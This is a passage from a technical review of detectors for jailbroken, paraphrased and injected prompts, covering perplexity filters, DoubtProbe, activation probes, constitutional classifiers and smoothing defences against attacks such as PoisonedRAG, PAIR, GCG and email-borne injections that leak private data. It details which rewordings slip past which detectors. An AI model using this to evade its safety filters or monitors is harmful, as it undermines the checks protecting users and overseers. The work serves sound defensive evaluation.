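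Perplexity sometimes catches fluent text, but Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that this depends heavily on the test set. They set a GPT-2 perplexity threshold at the 99th percentile of clean documents and tested it on passages released with PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false answers. It missed every passage, despite an AUROC of 0.773. When they used the attack's template to generate new passages for a medical collection, the same kind of threshold missed only 6.2%, with an AUROC of 0.993.

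Kumar and Sahaym found a related problem with RAGuard, a filter that compares the perplexity of different parts of a passage and checks the passage's similarity to the user's question. PoisonedRAG's code puts the exact target question at the start of every planted passage. When they deleted only that question, the system still retrieved 93% of the passages, but RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. At least 8 of the 21 published defence evaluations they surveyed used passages that included the question, so some of the detection rates in this literature probably depend on its presence. Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used.

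### Google's test on Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on its own models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the AI assistant, which reads the email when the user asks for a summary. The attack succeeds if the assistant then sends the attacker private information, such as a passport number. The filter scored only the incoming email, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails, a realistic limit on false alarms.

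They used three automated attacks. Two of them, TAP and Actor Critic, have a language model write and revise the instructions in natural language. The third, Beam Search, adds a string of random-looking tokens. The filter caught 75% of the Beam Search emails on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the TAP or Actor Critic emails on either model.

Shi and colleagues improved the result on nonsense strings by adjusting the window size. Of the sizes they tried, 20 tokens gave the best trade-off, with a detection rate of 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. They warn that a single threshold and window size may not suit all topics, because code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

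In a similar test on Gemini 2.0 that used calendar invitations, they measured attack success instead of detection. With the filter running, the best instruction from TAP still succeeded 99.8% of the time, the best from Beam Search 98%, and the best from Actor Critic 65%. The Beam Search result can be consistent with the detection rates on Gemini 1.5 because these figures describe only the most successful instruction each attack found. A filter that stops three-quarters of the attempts can still let the best one through.

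The researchers then repeated the attacks with the filter in place during the search. The best success rates were between 62% and 75%, lower than before for TAP and Beam Search. They suspect that a defence can make the feedback less useful to the search without making the model safer. If so, the higher success rate for each attack is the better estimate of the risk.

Defenders need another method to detect paraphrases, but a perplexity filter can still be a useful first check against nonsense strings because it takes little computation. Kumar and Sahaym's GPT-2 filter took about half a second per query on a desktop processor, with no graphics card. Jain and colleagues suggest passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them, which also makes false alarms less harmful.

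### Length, syntax, register and politeness

Besides perplexity, a classifier can describe a prompt's wording by its length, sentence structure, register (how formal or casual it is) and politeness.

Length is easy to measure but can mislead. It helped Alon and Kamfonas because GCG makes prompts longer, but a paraphrase can be any length. Kumar and Sahaym describe a published test in which the planted passages had 119 to 162 words and the ordinary ones had exactly 100. Counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999 on that test but would be useless against an attacker who wrote 100-word passages.

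Sentence structure has a similar weakness as a signal. Some earlier detectors look for typical features of jailbreaks, such as role-play framing. A paraphrase can remove these features, and harmless prompts can contain them. *BELLS-O* found many false alarms on harmless requests written in a jailbreak style.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, use features closer to register and politeness. They studied 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise by interviewing a patient simulated by a language model. They define "jailbreak" more broadly than usual, as any attempt to push the simulation off task or into unsafe or inappropriate behaviour, including jokes and asking for the diagnosis.

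Two annotators labelled each of 2,302 prompts from 158 conversations as a jailbreak or not, and six rated each prompt on four scales: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction (how far it pulls the conversation away from the case). The researchers then trained small language models to predict the average ratings from the text. The best model for each scale explained between 50% and 61% of the variation in the ratings. A classifier then used only the four predicted ratings to decide whether a prompt was a jailbreak.

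They compared seven types of classifier for this second step, testing them on 281 prompts from 11 conversations kept out of training. The most accurate was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its published scores imply that it caught 50 of 61 jailbreaks (82%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 220 other prompts (7.7%). Logistic regression, a much simpler method, caught 52 jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 22 other prompts. The paper also reports a test "ROC-AUC" of 0.871 for the random forest, but this equals the average of its accuracy on jailbreaks and its accuracy on other prompts. The figure therefore seems to come from yes-or-no decisions and isn't comparable with the AUROCs above.

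Some of the errors came from the predicted ratings. With human ratings instead, the random forest caught 55 of the 61 jailbreaks with 14 false alarms. Other errors would remain even with perfect ratings. Students who politely asked the model for the answer got past the detector because their prompts were professional and medically relevant. The instruction "Listen to his forehead", which sounds clinical but makes no sense, also got past it. The false alarms included half-finished sentences and friendly remarks such as "Good for you."

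Three-quarters of the random forest's alarms were correct, partly because about 22% of the test prompts were jailbreaks. On the service imagined earlier, with 100 attacks among a million prompts a day, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 82 true alarms and about 77,000 false ones.

The features would probably not transfer well either. Casual language is a warning sign when a student should be speaking to a patient, but it is normal in conversations with a general chatbot. Rating professionalism could even make attacks harder to detect, because language models tend to write politely and formally, and their paraphrase of a harmful request may sound more professional than the original. Nguyen and colleagues tested only on conversations from the same platform, and their data contain no benign paraphrases, so we don't know how the ratings change when a model rewrites a prompt.

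Relevance is the most promising of the four for other services with a narrow purpose. A bank's support assistant can expect questions about banking, so a request for malware would stand out however politely someone worded it. Checking relevance is closer to judging the request than its wording. It would not help the shop with its product descriptions, because the seller's nine-point text is polite, professional and entirely about a steel bottle.

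## Classifiers that look for the meaning behind the wording

A disguised request keeps its harmful meaning, so a detector that works out what a prompt is asking for can disregard the wording.

Looking for the meaning doesn't help detect tuned texts. Suppose a detector's score depends only on meaning. The seller's bottle description that scored 9 means the same as the original that scored 6, so the detector flags both or neither, whatever the threshold. Over many such pairs, its detection rate on adversarial paraphrases equals its false-positive rate on benign paraphrases at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Understanding the texts better wouldn't raise it. A detector that beats 0.5 on this comparison must be picking up something about the wording.

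The argument doesn't apply to disguised requests, because the harmless prompts that look similar mean something different. Detecting disguised requests is still hard in practice, because the defender has to check every prompt for a hidden meaning at a tolerable cost.

### Checking structure and meaning with DoubtProbe

Yin and colleagues built DoubtProbe for defenders with only black-box access. It analyses each prompt with four calls to a language model. The first call breaks the prompt into a structured summary, which lists the task, the user's stated goal, each block of text, code or data, and any procedure for assembling content from pieces. The second rewrites the request from that summary, without access to the original. A comparison call then checks whether the rewrite has lost important details, and an audit call checks whether the original is a request for practical help with wrongdoing.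 DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either check finds a problem.

The summary, rewrite and comparison form a structure check, which does not assess whether the request is safe. It works because a request scattered through code often gets lost in the summary. In one test case, an attacker had hidden a harmful goal in a programming exercise. The summary listed three blocks of code without their contents, the rewrite became a vague request for help with a program, and the comparison flagged the mismatch. The summary usually preserves a fluently paraphrased request, so only the audit can catch that kind of attack.

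The test results fit this explanation. The researchers used Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model, both as the target and to run the four calls. They removed each part of the defence in turn. The middle three columns below show the share of attack prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Defence | Fluent rewordings found by PAIR | Role-play templates | Requests hidden in code (Python Stack) | Harmless prompts refused |
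|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 42.8% | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| Structure check only | 34.2% | 42.3% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Audit only | 4.9% | 32.6% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Both | 4.9% | 24.9% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Of the 82 PAIR prompts, 37 worked with no defence, 28 worked with the structure check alone, and 4 worked with the audit, whether or not the structure check also ran. The protection against fluent rewordings therefore came from the audit, which asks a large model directly whether a request is harmful.

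The combined figure in the role-play column is harder to explain. It would be at least about 32% if DoubtProbe simply blocked whatever either part blocked alone. In the full system, the audit's instructions also include the rewritten request, which may help it detect what was hidden in the original. Variation between runs could also explain some of the gap.

These attack success rates don't translate directly into detection rates. Even without a defence, the target gave no harmful answer to 45 of the PAIR prompts, and the published results don't show how many of those DoubtProbe flagged. DoubtProbe stopped about 33 (89%) of the 37 prompts that worked without a defence. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 75% and 96%.

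DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of 805 ordinary instructions and 1.6% of 775 harmless prompts that look suspicious. When the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 70B, the rates rose to 6.8% and 2.3%. On a service with a million prompts a day, a 2% rate means 20,000 false alarms a day. Both parts of DoubtProbe return only pass or block, with no score, so the defender can't reduce false alarms by accepting less detection. The false-positive rate on harmless paraphrases is unknown because neither test set consists of them.

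The researchers reported that Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier from Meta, refused 83% of the same ordinary instructions. A rate that high would make the classifier unusable, so it probably results from how they ran it, and the comparison with DoubtProbe is not very informative.

In a test of ten prompts sent one at a time, the defence added only 5% to the waiting time because it runs while the target model is writing its reply. It uses much more computing power than this short delay suggests, because every prompt needs four extra calls to a model with 70 billion or more parameters.

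DoubtProbe doesn't learn from examples of attacks, so it couldn't be tested by holding one kind of attack out of its training set. Yin and colleagues also avoided mentioning particular benchmarks in its instructions. Three attacks that could adapt to the defence succeeded on 4 to 22% of goals.

Some of the remaining failures are disagreements about what counts as harmful. One prompt that got through asked for procedural detail about evading the law, presented as fiction. The rewrite preserved the request, and the audit classified it as acceptable. Recovering the meaning more accurately would not have changed that result, but a stricter rule about fiction might have.

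### Matching prompts against a memory of past attacks

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, store signatures of earlier attacks and compare new prompts with them, by analogy with the immune system. Each signature is a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of an open-weight model produces at the end of the prompt. It serves as an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. A reworded attack can therefore match a stored one even if the two share few words.

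The memory holds signatures of both attacks and harmless prompts. For a new prompt with signature h, the system retrieves the most similar stored signatures and averages the attacks into one list, a, and the harmless prompts into another, b. It provisionally labels the prompt a jailbreak if

cos(h, a) > cos(h, b)

where cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The system uses the layer at which the stored attacks and harmless prompts differ most.

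Two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then check the label. One drafts a reply or a refusal, and the other checks whether the draft is appropriate and can send it back for another attempt. The system stores the outcome with the signature, so it can learn a new attack without retraining any model.

The researchers tested it on five open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with 850 prompts from each of six attacks. On PAIR, the closest of the six to paraphrasing, it detected 76 to 98% of prompts, depending on the model. Prompts translated into Zulu were much harder to detect, with detection rates from 19% on two of the models to 92% on Mistral 7B.

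The abstract gives 98% accuracy, but the detailed results are lower. The published averages for the five models range from 74 to 94%, but they mix accuracy with F1. Averaging only the accuracy figures gives 70 to 93%.

Even the term "accuracy" is misleading here, because the published figures appear to be detection rates on attacks alone. If every test prompt is an attack, a detector can't raise a false alarm, and an accuracy of A always gives an F1 of 2A/(1 + A). The published pairs of accuracy and F1 follow that formula almost exactly. A program that flagged every prompt would score 100% on such a test. Leng and colleagues describe false alarms as rare on three other collections that include harmless prompts, but there is no false-positive rate to compare with the detection rate for the six attacks.

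The memory's contribution is also uncertain. On Llama 2 7B, the memory alone caught 72% of PAIR prompts, the two GPT-4o mini checks alone caught 57%, and the full system caught 76%. But adding the memory cut detection of requests encoded in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, from 88% to 60%. Across all six attacks, the checks alone caught an average of 71% and the full system 70%. The memory seems to help with some rewordings that resemble stored ones but make the checks less accurate on other attacks.

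A detector that works by recognition most needs to be tested on unfamiliar attacks. Leng and colleagues found that detection improved over ten rounds of attack as the memory filled, and they report about 85% accuracy on a set of jailbreaks they describe as previously unseen. Their main results don't separate new kinds of attack from those already in the memory, so they can't show how well the system detects a new method of rewording.

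Each prompt needs one pass through the open-weight model and at least two calls to GPT-4o mini. Leng and colleagues report an added delay of around 10 seconds, although their throughput figure of 0.34 implies about 3 seconds if it means queries per second. A company could use the method to protect a closed model, since any open-weight model can supply the signatures. In the tests, however, the attacks had targeted the same model that supplied the signatures.

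Storing the system's own verdicts creates another risk. If the checks mistake a harmless, machine-polished prompt for an attack, its stored signature could cause false alarms on similar prompts later. Leng and colleagues hold new entries in a temporary store and promote only novel attacks and high-quality examples. This should reduce the problem, but the selection depends on the same verdicts.

### Reading the model's internal activity

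A defender who runs the target model can use the model's hidden states for detection. The model computes them anyway, so a detector can read them with almost no extra computation. They may also contain information that a smaller classifier would miss, because the target has to extract the meaning of a disguised request before it can answer it.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, try to separate a prompt's goal (what it asks for) from its framing (how it presents the request). They had GPT-4.1 write some prompts with the same goal but different framings, and others with the same framing but different goals. They then trained a small network on the resulting 6,269 prompts to turn a hidden state into two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing.

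The FrameShield detector uses only the framing list. It learns the normal range of framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts, then scores a new prompt by how far its framing falls outside the main directions in which the harmless framings vary. The threshold is the score that 5% of harmless prompts should exceed if their framings follow a bell curve.

Across eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the better of FrameShield's two versions classified 74 to 94% of prompts correctly. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses internal activity, classified 59 to 75% correctly. Farzam and colleagues report accuracy and F1 in these comparisons, so the detection rate at a known false-positive rate is unclear. The 5% target may not hold on real traffic, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with a similar detector.

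Goal and framing are only partly separated. On Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and goal explained 18%. Some of FrameShield's success may therefore come from detecting the harmful goals it is supposed to ignore. To the extent that it does respond to framing alone, it will probably also flag harmless requests presented like jailbreaks.

Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should work on goals absent from its training data, because it classifies prompts by their framing. For paraphrasing attacks, it matters more whether the detector works on unfamiliar framings. GPT-4.1 wrote framings for both the training data and the main test set, using PAIR prompts as examples, so results on that test set don't show how well the detector would handle a different rewriter.

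Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, use the model's internal activity to interrupt an attack. They trained a simple classifier for each layer of the model, and their method skips the layers where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeds 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

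Those numbers combine detection with the effect of skipping layers, and a garbled answer to a jailbreak counted as a success. The training jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the test jailbreaks and mostly relied on role-play or instructions to ignore the rules. The test included no PAIR or GCG prompts, so it provides little evidence about paraphrases found by careful search. The similar detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested missed most persuasive paraphrases on Llama 2.

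Internal activity isn't beyond an attacker's influence, either: *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack that defeats JBShield by targeting its decision rule.

### The guard classifiers that large providers use

The evidence for the methods above comes mostly from small tests on open-weight models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published results for guard classifiers on its own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of restricted and permitted content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes purifying controlled chemicals, and permitted content includes school chemistry and the properties of household products.

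A language model without safety training writes examples of harmful and harmless prompts and replies. The researchers then create more examples by paraphrasing these with a language model, translating them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. They train one classifier to classify prompts and another to classify replies as the protected model writes them. Both classifiers are language models, so they can interpret many different wordings even before this training.

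The training data for the early system included altered versions of both harmful and harmless examples, which should discourage the classifiers from treating paraphrasing itself as a warning sign.

The early system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, far too much for actual use. The next version refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions. In an automated test, the share of jailbreak attempts that the system blocked rose from 14% to over 95%.

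Before that, Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack the early system. Rewording harmful questions to sound innocuous was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports. However, when the researchers gave a sample of the attackers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% got answers with at least half the expected harmful detail. The researchers suggest that many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. If so, some of the prompts that the classifier seemed to miss were requests for less harmful information, which it was arguably right to allow.

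On the same sample, the normally trained model gave such answers to about 14% of prompts. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

Anthropic later developed a version of the system that needs much less computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) screen all traffic with a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in the model's internal activity by learned weights and adds up the results. For one 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

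If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The researchers found that the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the combination caught attacks that one of them alone would have missed.

The system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. At a million queries a day, that is 500 refusals, some of them presumably correct. The classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful requests in general are much less distinctive, so a defender who wants to catch every kind should expect more false alarms.

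Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but they also measured 0.073% for the previous generation of classifiers and 0.036% for a two-stage version without the probe. The new system's clearer gain is in efficiency, since it needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the previous generation needed.

Paid attackers also tried to break it, over an estimated 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability but no method that produced detailed enough answers to all eight target questions. In a separate test on about 7,000 saved exchanges, the researchers used only attackers whose work was not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. Testing on new attackers gives stronger evidence than randomly splitting one set of attacks, but different people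 can still use the same rewording methods.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage looks for topics. In biology, for example, a fast classifier decides whether the content concerns the subject, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content that does. A paraphrase that keeps its meaning will usually keep its topic, so this filter should be hard to avoid by rewording alone. Code words and extended metaphors could still hide the topic. The second stage also has to separate dangerous requests from many legitimate questions about biology.

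### When a classifier learns the style of known attacks

A classifier trained on rewordings may learn the style of the model that wrote them instead of the harmful meaning. It then performs well until an attacker uses a different rewriter.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found a similar problem in a simple classifier that sorted models' replies by word frequency. It had learned to recognise the style of tutorials, which accounted for many of its false positives. Larger classifiers have more capacity to learn meaning, but they can still rely on style if that is enough to sort the training examples.

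To test whether a classifier has learned meaning, a defender needs harmful and harmless requests on similar topics and two rewriters, only one of which was used to produce the training data. The defender rewords every request with each rewriter, keeps the threshold fixed and measures how often the classifier flags each group. If it has learned meaning, it should flag harmful requests at similar rates under both rewriters and rarely flag harmless ones.

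Suppose instead that the classifier catches 95% of harmful requests paraphrased by the familiar rewriter but 60% of those paraphrased by the new one. Suppose it also flags 1% of harmless prompts in their original wording and 30% after the familiar rewriter has paraphrased them. The drop from 95% to 60% suggests that the classifier depends on features of the familiar rewriter, and the rise from 1% to 30% confirms that those features can trigger an alarm even when the request is harmless.

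Sharma and colleagues tested a classifier system on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts that used transformations absent from the training data. These included some entirely new jailbreaks and some that people had designed to get past classifiers. The researchers kept a transformed prompt only if it still drew an answer similar to the original question's, so changes of meaning shouldn't explain the results. The system blocked over 95% of these attempts.

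They also compared classifiers of five sizes. Among those that read prompts, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar transformations shrank as the classifier grew, and training on more kinds of transformation generally improved detection. This suggests that a small classifier is more likely to depend on style. But the training transformations included paraphrasing by a language model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar paraphraser.

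To test harmless requests, Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on ordinary conversations, chemistry questions and exam questions, but they did not apply the same transformations to them. The closest evidence comes from *BELLS-O*, which found high false-positive rates on harmless requests written in a jailbreak style. None of these studies tests classifiers on both a new paraphraser and harmless requests reworded in the same way, so a defender choosing a classifier has to run that test. The results could differ considerably between products. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that WildGuard, an open guard classifier, handled changes of wording better than changes of spelling, while Llama Guard 3 showed the reverse.

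## Rewording the prompt again and comparing the results

A defender can reword a prompt and check whether the target model's behaviour changes, instead of judging the prompt from its text. An attack that depends on exact phrasing may fail once reworded. The test needs only black-box access and works without examples of earlier attacks.

The defender makes N reworded copies of the prompt, sends each to the target model and counts the refusals. The defender can block attacks by majority vote, refusing the prompt if the model refused more than half of the copies. Fewer refusals can be enough to flag a prompt as a possible attack, since it is suspicious for the model to refuse some copies and answer others. When the model scores or recommends things and rarely refuses, the defender compares its answers instead.

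Rewording can also turn a refusal into an answer. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) made small changes to prompts that models normally refuse, without changing their meaning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each refused more than 94% of the altered prompts, but about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that wasn't refused. A defender who rewords each prompt once and shows the user the resulting answer would therefore sometimes help an attacker, so it is safer to use the reworded prompts only for detecting attacks.

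### An example with seven copies

Suppose each copy has a probability α of breaking the attack, meaning that the target model refuses it. If the copies are independent, the probability that the model refuses at least r of the seven is

P = Σ C(7, i) αⁱ (1 − α)⁷⁻ⁱ, summed from i = r to 7

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i copies out of seven. A majority vote uses r = 4.

| Refusals needed | α = 0.9 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.02 |
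|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | over 99.9% | 92% | 13% |
| 2 of 7 | over 99.9% | 67% | 0.8% |
| 3 of 7 | over 99.9% | 35% | 0.03% |
| 4 of 7 (majority) | 99.7% | 13% | 0.0005% |

Every rule catches an attack that rewording breaks 90% of the time. When rewording breaks the attack only 30% of the time (α = 0.3), a majority vote stops it 13% of the time, compared with 30% for a single rewording. The vote favours the more common outcome, so an attack that survives most rewordings becomes more likely to succeed. Flagging any prompt that gets at least two refusals would catch 67% of these attacks.

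The last column describes an attack that still works after almost every rewording, but also a harmless prompt if the model refuses 2% of its rewordings. Every rule's detection rate then equals its false-positive rate, and making more copies changes both equally. If α is zero, the model never refuses, however many copies the defender makes.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and averages over many prompts can be misleading. If half of all attacks always break when reworded and half never do, the average α is 0.5, but the vote stops half of them however many copies it uses. Similarly, if the model refuses 2% of harmless prompts however they are worded, the false-positive rate is 2% under all four rules.

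### The extra model calls

Each copy can take three language model calls: one to reword the prompt, one to answer it and one to judge whether the answer is a refusal. Seven copies add 21 calls per prompt, or 21 million a day for a service that receives a million prompts a day. Small models can do the rewording and judging, and a search for standard refusal phrases can replace the judge, but the target model still has to answer seven extra prompts. *SALLIE* (2026) notes that defences of this type work with black-box access but need repeated model calls.

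A defender could save money by testing only prompts that a cheaper check finds suspicious. If that check flagged 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, 21 calls per tested prompt would average about 1.2 calls per prompt across all traffic. But the rewording test could not catch attacks that the first check missed.

### Character noise and meaning-preserving rewriting

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the vote as a defence against jailbreaks. The method, designed for nonsense strings like GCG's, changes random characters in each copy, which needs no language model. The paper's GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including 95 of nonsense. Replacing 10% of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the nonsense. That is usually enough to break the attack, because the search tuned the string precisely.

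With more than six copies of the prompt, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an early open-weight model, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. It was less effective against PAIR's fluent prompts, halving their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. A fluent sentence is usually readable even with 16 typing errors, so the attack can still work.

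The noise also makes harmless prompts harder to answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With more noise, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some automated judges counted that reply as a successful jailbreak.

Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee that assumes an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a probability estimated from real attacks. It leaves changes of meaning or phrasing to future work, so it doesn't cover defenders who paraphrase.

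*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the noise with seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrasing, summarising and correcting spelling. A language model rewrites the prompt, and a small trained network can choose which kinds of rewriting to use. The table shows results with ten copies of each prompt. The PAIR prompts cover 50 harmful goals and were all found by attacking the undefended models. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to harmless instructions over an older model's answers.

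| Change made to each copy | PAIR success, Vicuna | PAIR success, GPT-3.5 | Answers preferred, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 100% | 92% | 86.9% |
| Random character replacement | 46% | 60% | 58.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 40% | 50% | 76.0% |
| Summarising | 28% | 34% | 63.1% |
| Rewriting chosen by the network | 20% | 28% | 84.4% |

The GPT-3.5 result for character replacement is much weaker than the 29-fold reduction in the original SmoothLLM paper, so these numbers depend heavily on the test set-up.

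Summarising stopped more attacks than paraphrasing, probably because it removes some of the prompt's content. Many PAIR prompts put the request inside a story, which a faithful paraphrase keeps and a summary may drop. Summaries also lose details that honest users need, as the last column shows. The trained network avoided much of this loss by mostly summarising or reformatting attacks and making smaller changes to harmless prompts. It had learned from other PAIR prompts and from other instructions in one of the harmless test collections, so it may choose less well on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

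### The 2026 audit

Both methods were developed when models were much weaker. Pratap and colleagues, whose audit tested perplexity filtering on 100 mostly fluent jailbreaks, also ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and semantic smoothing with seven. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
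| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all six models | 13.33% | 15.17% | 16.00% |

Neither method reduced the mean. The increases are small enough to be chance: a standard test gives p-values of about 0.36 for SmoothLLM and 0.14 for semantic smoothing. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the defence had no effect.)

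Pratap and colleagues also report that, with semantic smoothing, the model tended to either refuse all copies of a prompt or answer all of them. A detector based on disagreement between the responses would therefore have flagged few prompts.

They draw most attention to Phi-4, where successful prompts rose from 24 to 38 out of 100 with SmoothLLM. They report p ≈ 0.03 and suggest that the noise weakened the model's refusals. But they make 30 such comparisons, five defences on six models, and don't correct for how many they make. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value below about 0.0017, far lower than the one they report. The rise would not meet the corrected limit even if we counted only SmoothLLM's results on Phi-4 and Granite, the two models that complied without a defence, since two comparisons require p below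 0.025.

A paired test would be better and might change that verdict. The researchers' test treats the two sets of 100 prompts as unrelated, although they are the same prompts. A paired test would use only the prompts whose outcome changed. If 14 prompts started working and none stopped, p would be about 0.0001, and the rise would remain significant after correction for all 30 comparisons. It would also remain significant if one or two prompts had stopped working, but not if three or more had. The published totals don't show how many prompts changed in each direction, but the researchers released the individual records.

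Several results probably changed in each direction, because models are inconsistent even when the wording stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts.

Voting could also raise attack success even if the noise doesn't weaken the model's safety. If a prompt works 70% of the time and the noise has no effect, the attack will succeed on a majority of seven copies 87% of the time. The Phi-4 result is therefore weak evidence that character noise makes a model less safe. The audit provides stronger evidence that neither method noticeably protected against these prompts.

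### Ordinary rewording also changes answers

A defender can't treat every change in the answers as a sign of attack, because models also respond differently to benign paraphrases. *LLM Whisperer* measured this with requests for recommendations. The researchers had ChatGPT write three to ten versions of a question for each of 77 product categories, and six to eight versions for each of eleven societal topics, such as which country won the space race. They collected 1,000 answers to each version from each of six small open-weight models and counted how often the openings of the answers mentioned a given brand or concept.

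The largest difference between two versions was 100 percentage points for brands and 99.8 for societal concepts, but the average gap between the versions with the most and fewest mentions was 3.6 to 18.6 points for brands, depending on the model, and 5.9 to 25.2 points for societal concepts.

Each version got 1,000 answers, so random variation explains very little of this. Differences in content explain some of it, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to add details, and the two questions behind the 100-point gap asked for pressure cookers with different features. A defender's rewriter could cause similar changes by adding or dropping a detail.

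The study's main attack replaced a few words with synonyms to favour a chosen brand, as a company that suggests prompts to users might do. It raised mentions of the brand by an average of only 0.43 to 2.05 points, though the largest increase was 78 points. The averages aren't directly comparable with the gaps above, but they suggest that a typical attack would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation. The strongest attacks still matter, because in a survey of 845 people that used six of the most effective altered prompts, participants mostly gave the altered and original prompts similar ratings but noticed the promoted brand more often in five of the six product categories.

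Rewording a harmless prompt can change the model's answer, which causes many false alarms in practice. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes eight altered copies of a prompt, converts the answers to embeddings and flags the prompt if any two answers differ too much. It also flags the prompt if the model refuses every copy. Comparing answers lets it detect attacks that never involve a refusal, such as hidden instructions that make a spam filter approve a message.

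The researchers tested this method with GPT-3.5 on 4,000 successful attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts. It caught 86% of the attacks, and its published scores imply a false-positive rate of 13.8%. At these rates, a service that receives 100 attacks among a million prompts a day would get 86 true alarms and about 138,000 false ones. Both rates are probably optimistic, since the researchers chose the threshold using 70% of the same data.

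JailGuard's false-positive rate depended heavily on how it changed the prompt. The scores imply a rate of 8% when it only inserted punctuation, 21% when it translated the prompt into another language and back, and 28% when it replaced words with synonyms. The researchers attribute the higher rates for translation and synonyms to slight changes in meaning.

The defender therefore has to set the threshold by running the same rewording test on harmless prompts. Running some prompts several times without rewording them shows how much of the disagreement is random. The harmless prompts should include some that look risky, such as the paraphrases from Anonto and colleagues, because models refuse those inconsistently.

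### Choosing a baseline for the bottle description

When testing for tuned texts, the baseline texts must also have scores similar to the tested text's. Suppose honest descriptions in a shop average 6 points, and product and wording each add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 point. A seller's bottle would average 6.5 across ordinary wordings, but the seller tried 100 wordings and found one that scores 9. The shop makes seven rewordings and subtracts their average score from the original's. The expected drop is 2.5 points, so a threshold at that value would catch about half of such sellers.

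Across all honest descriptions, the average drop in score is zero, and only 1% drop by 2.5 points or more. But an honest description that scored 9 probably also benefited from lucky wording. Its expected drop is 1.5 points, and 11% of such descriptions would drop by at least 2.5 points. A shop that used all honest descriptions as its baseline would therefore expect a false-positive rate of 1%, but the rate among products at the top of the page would be 11%.

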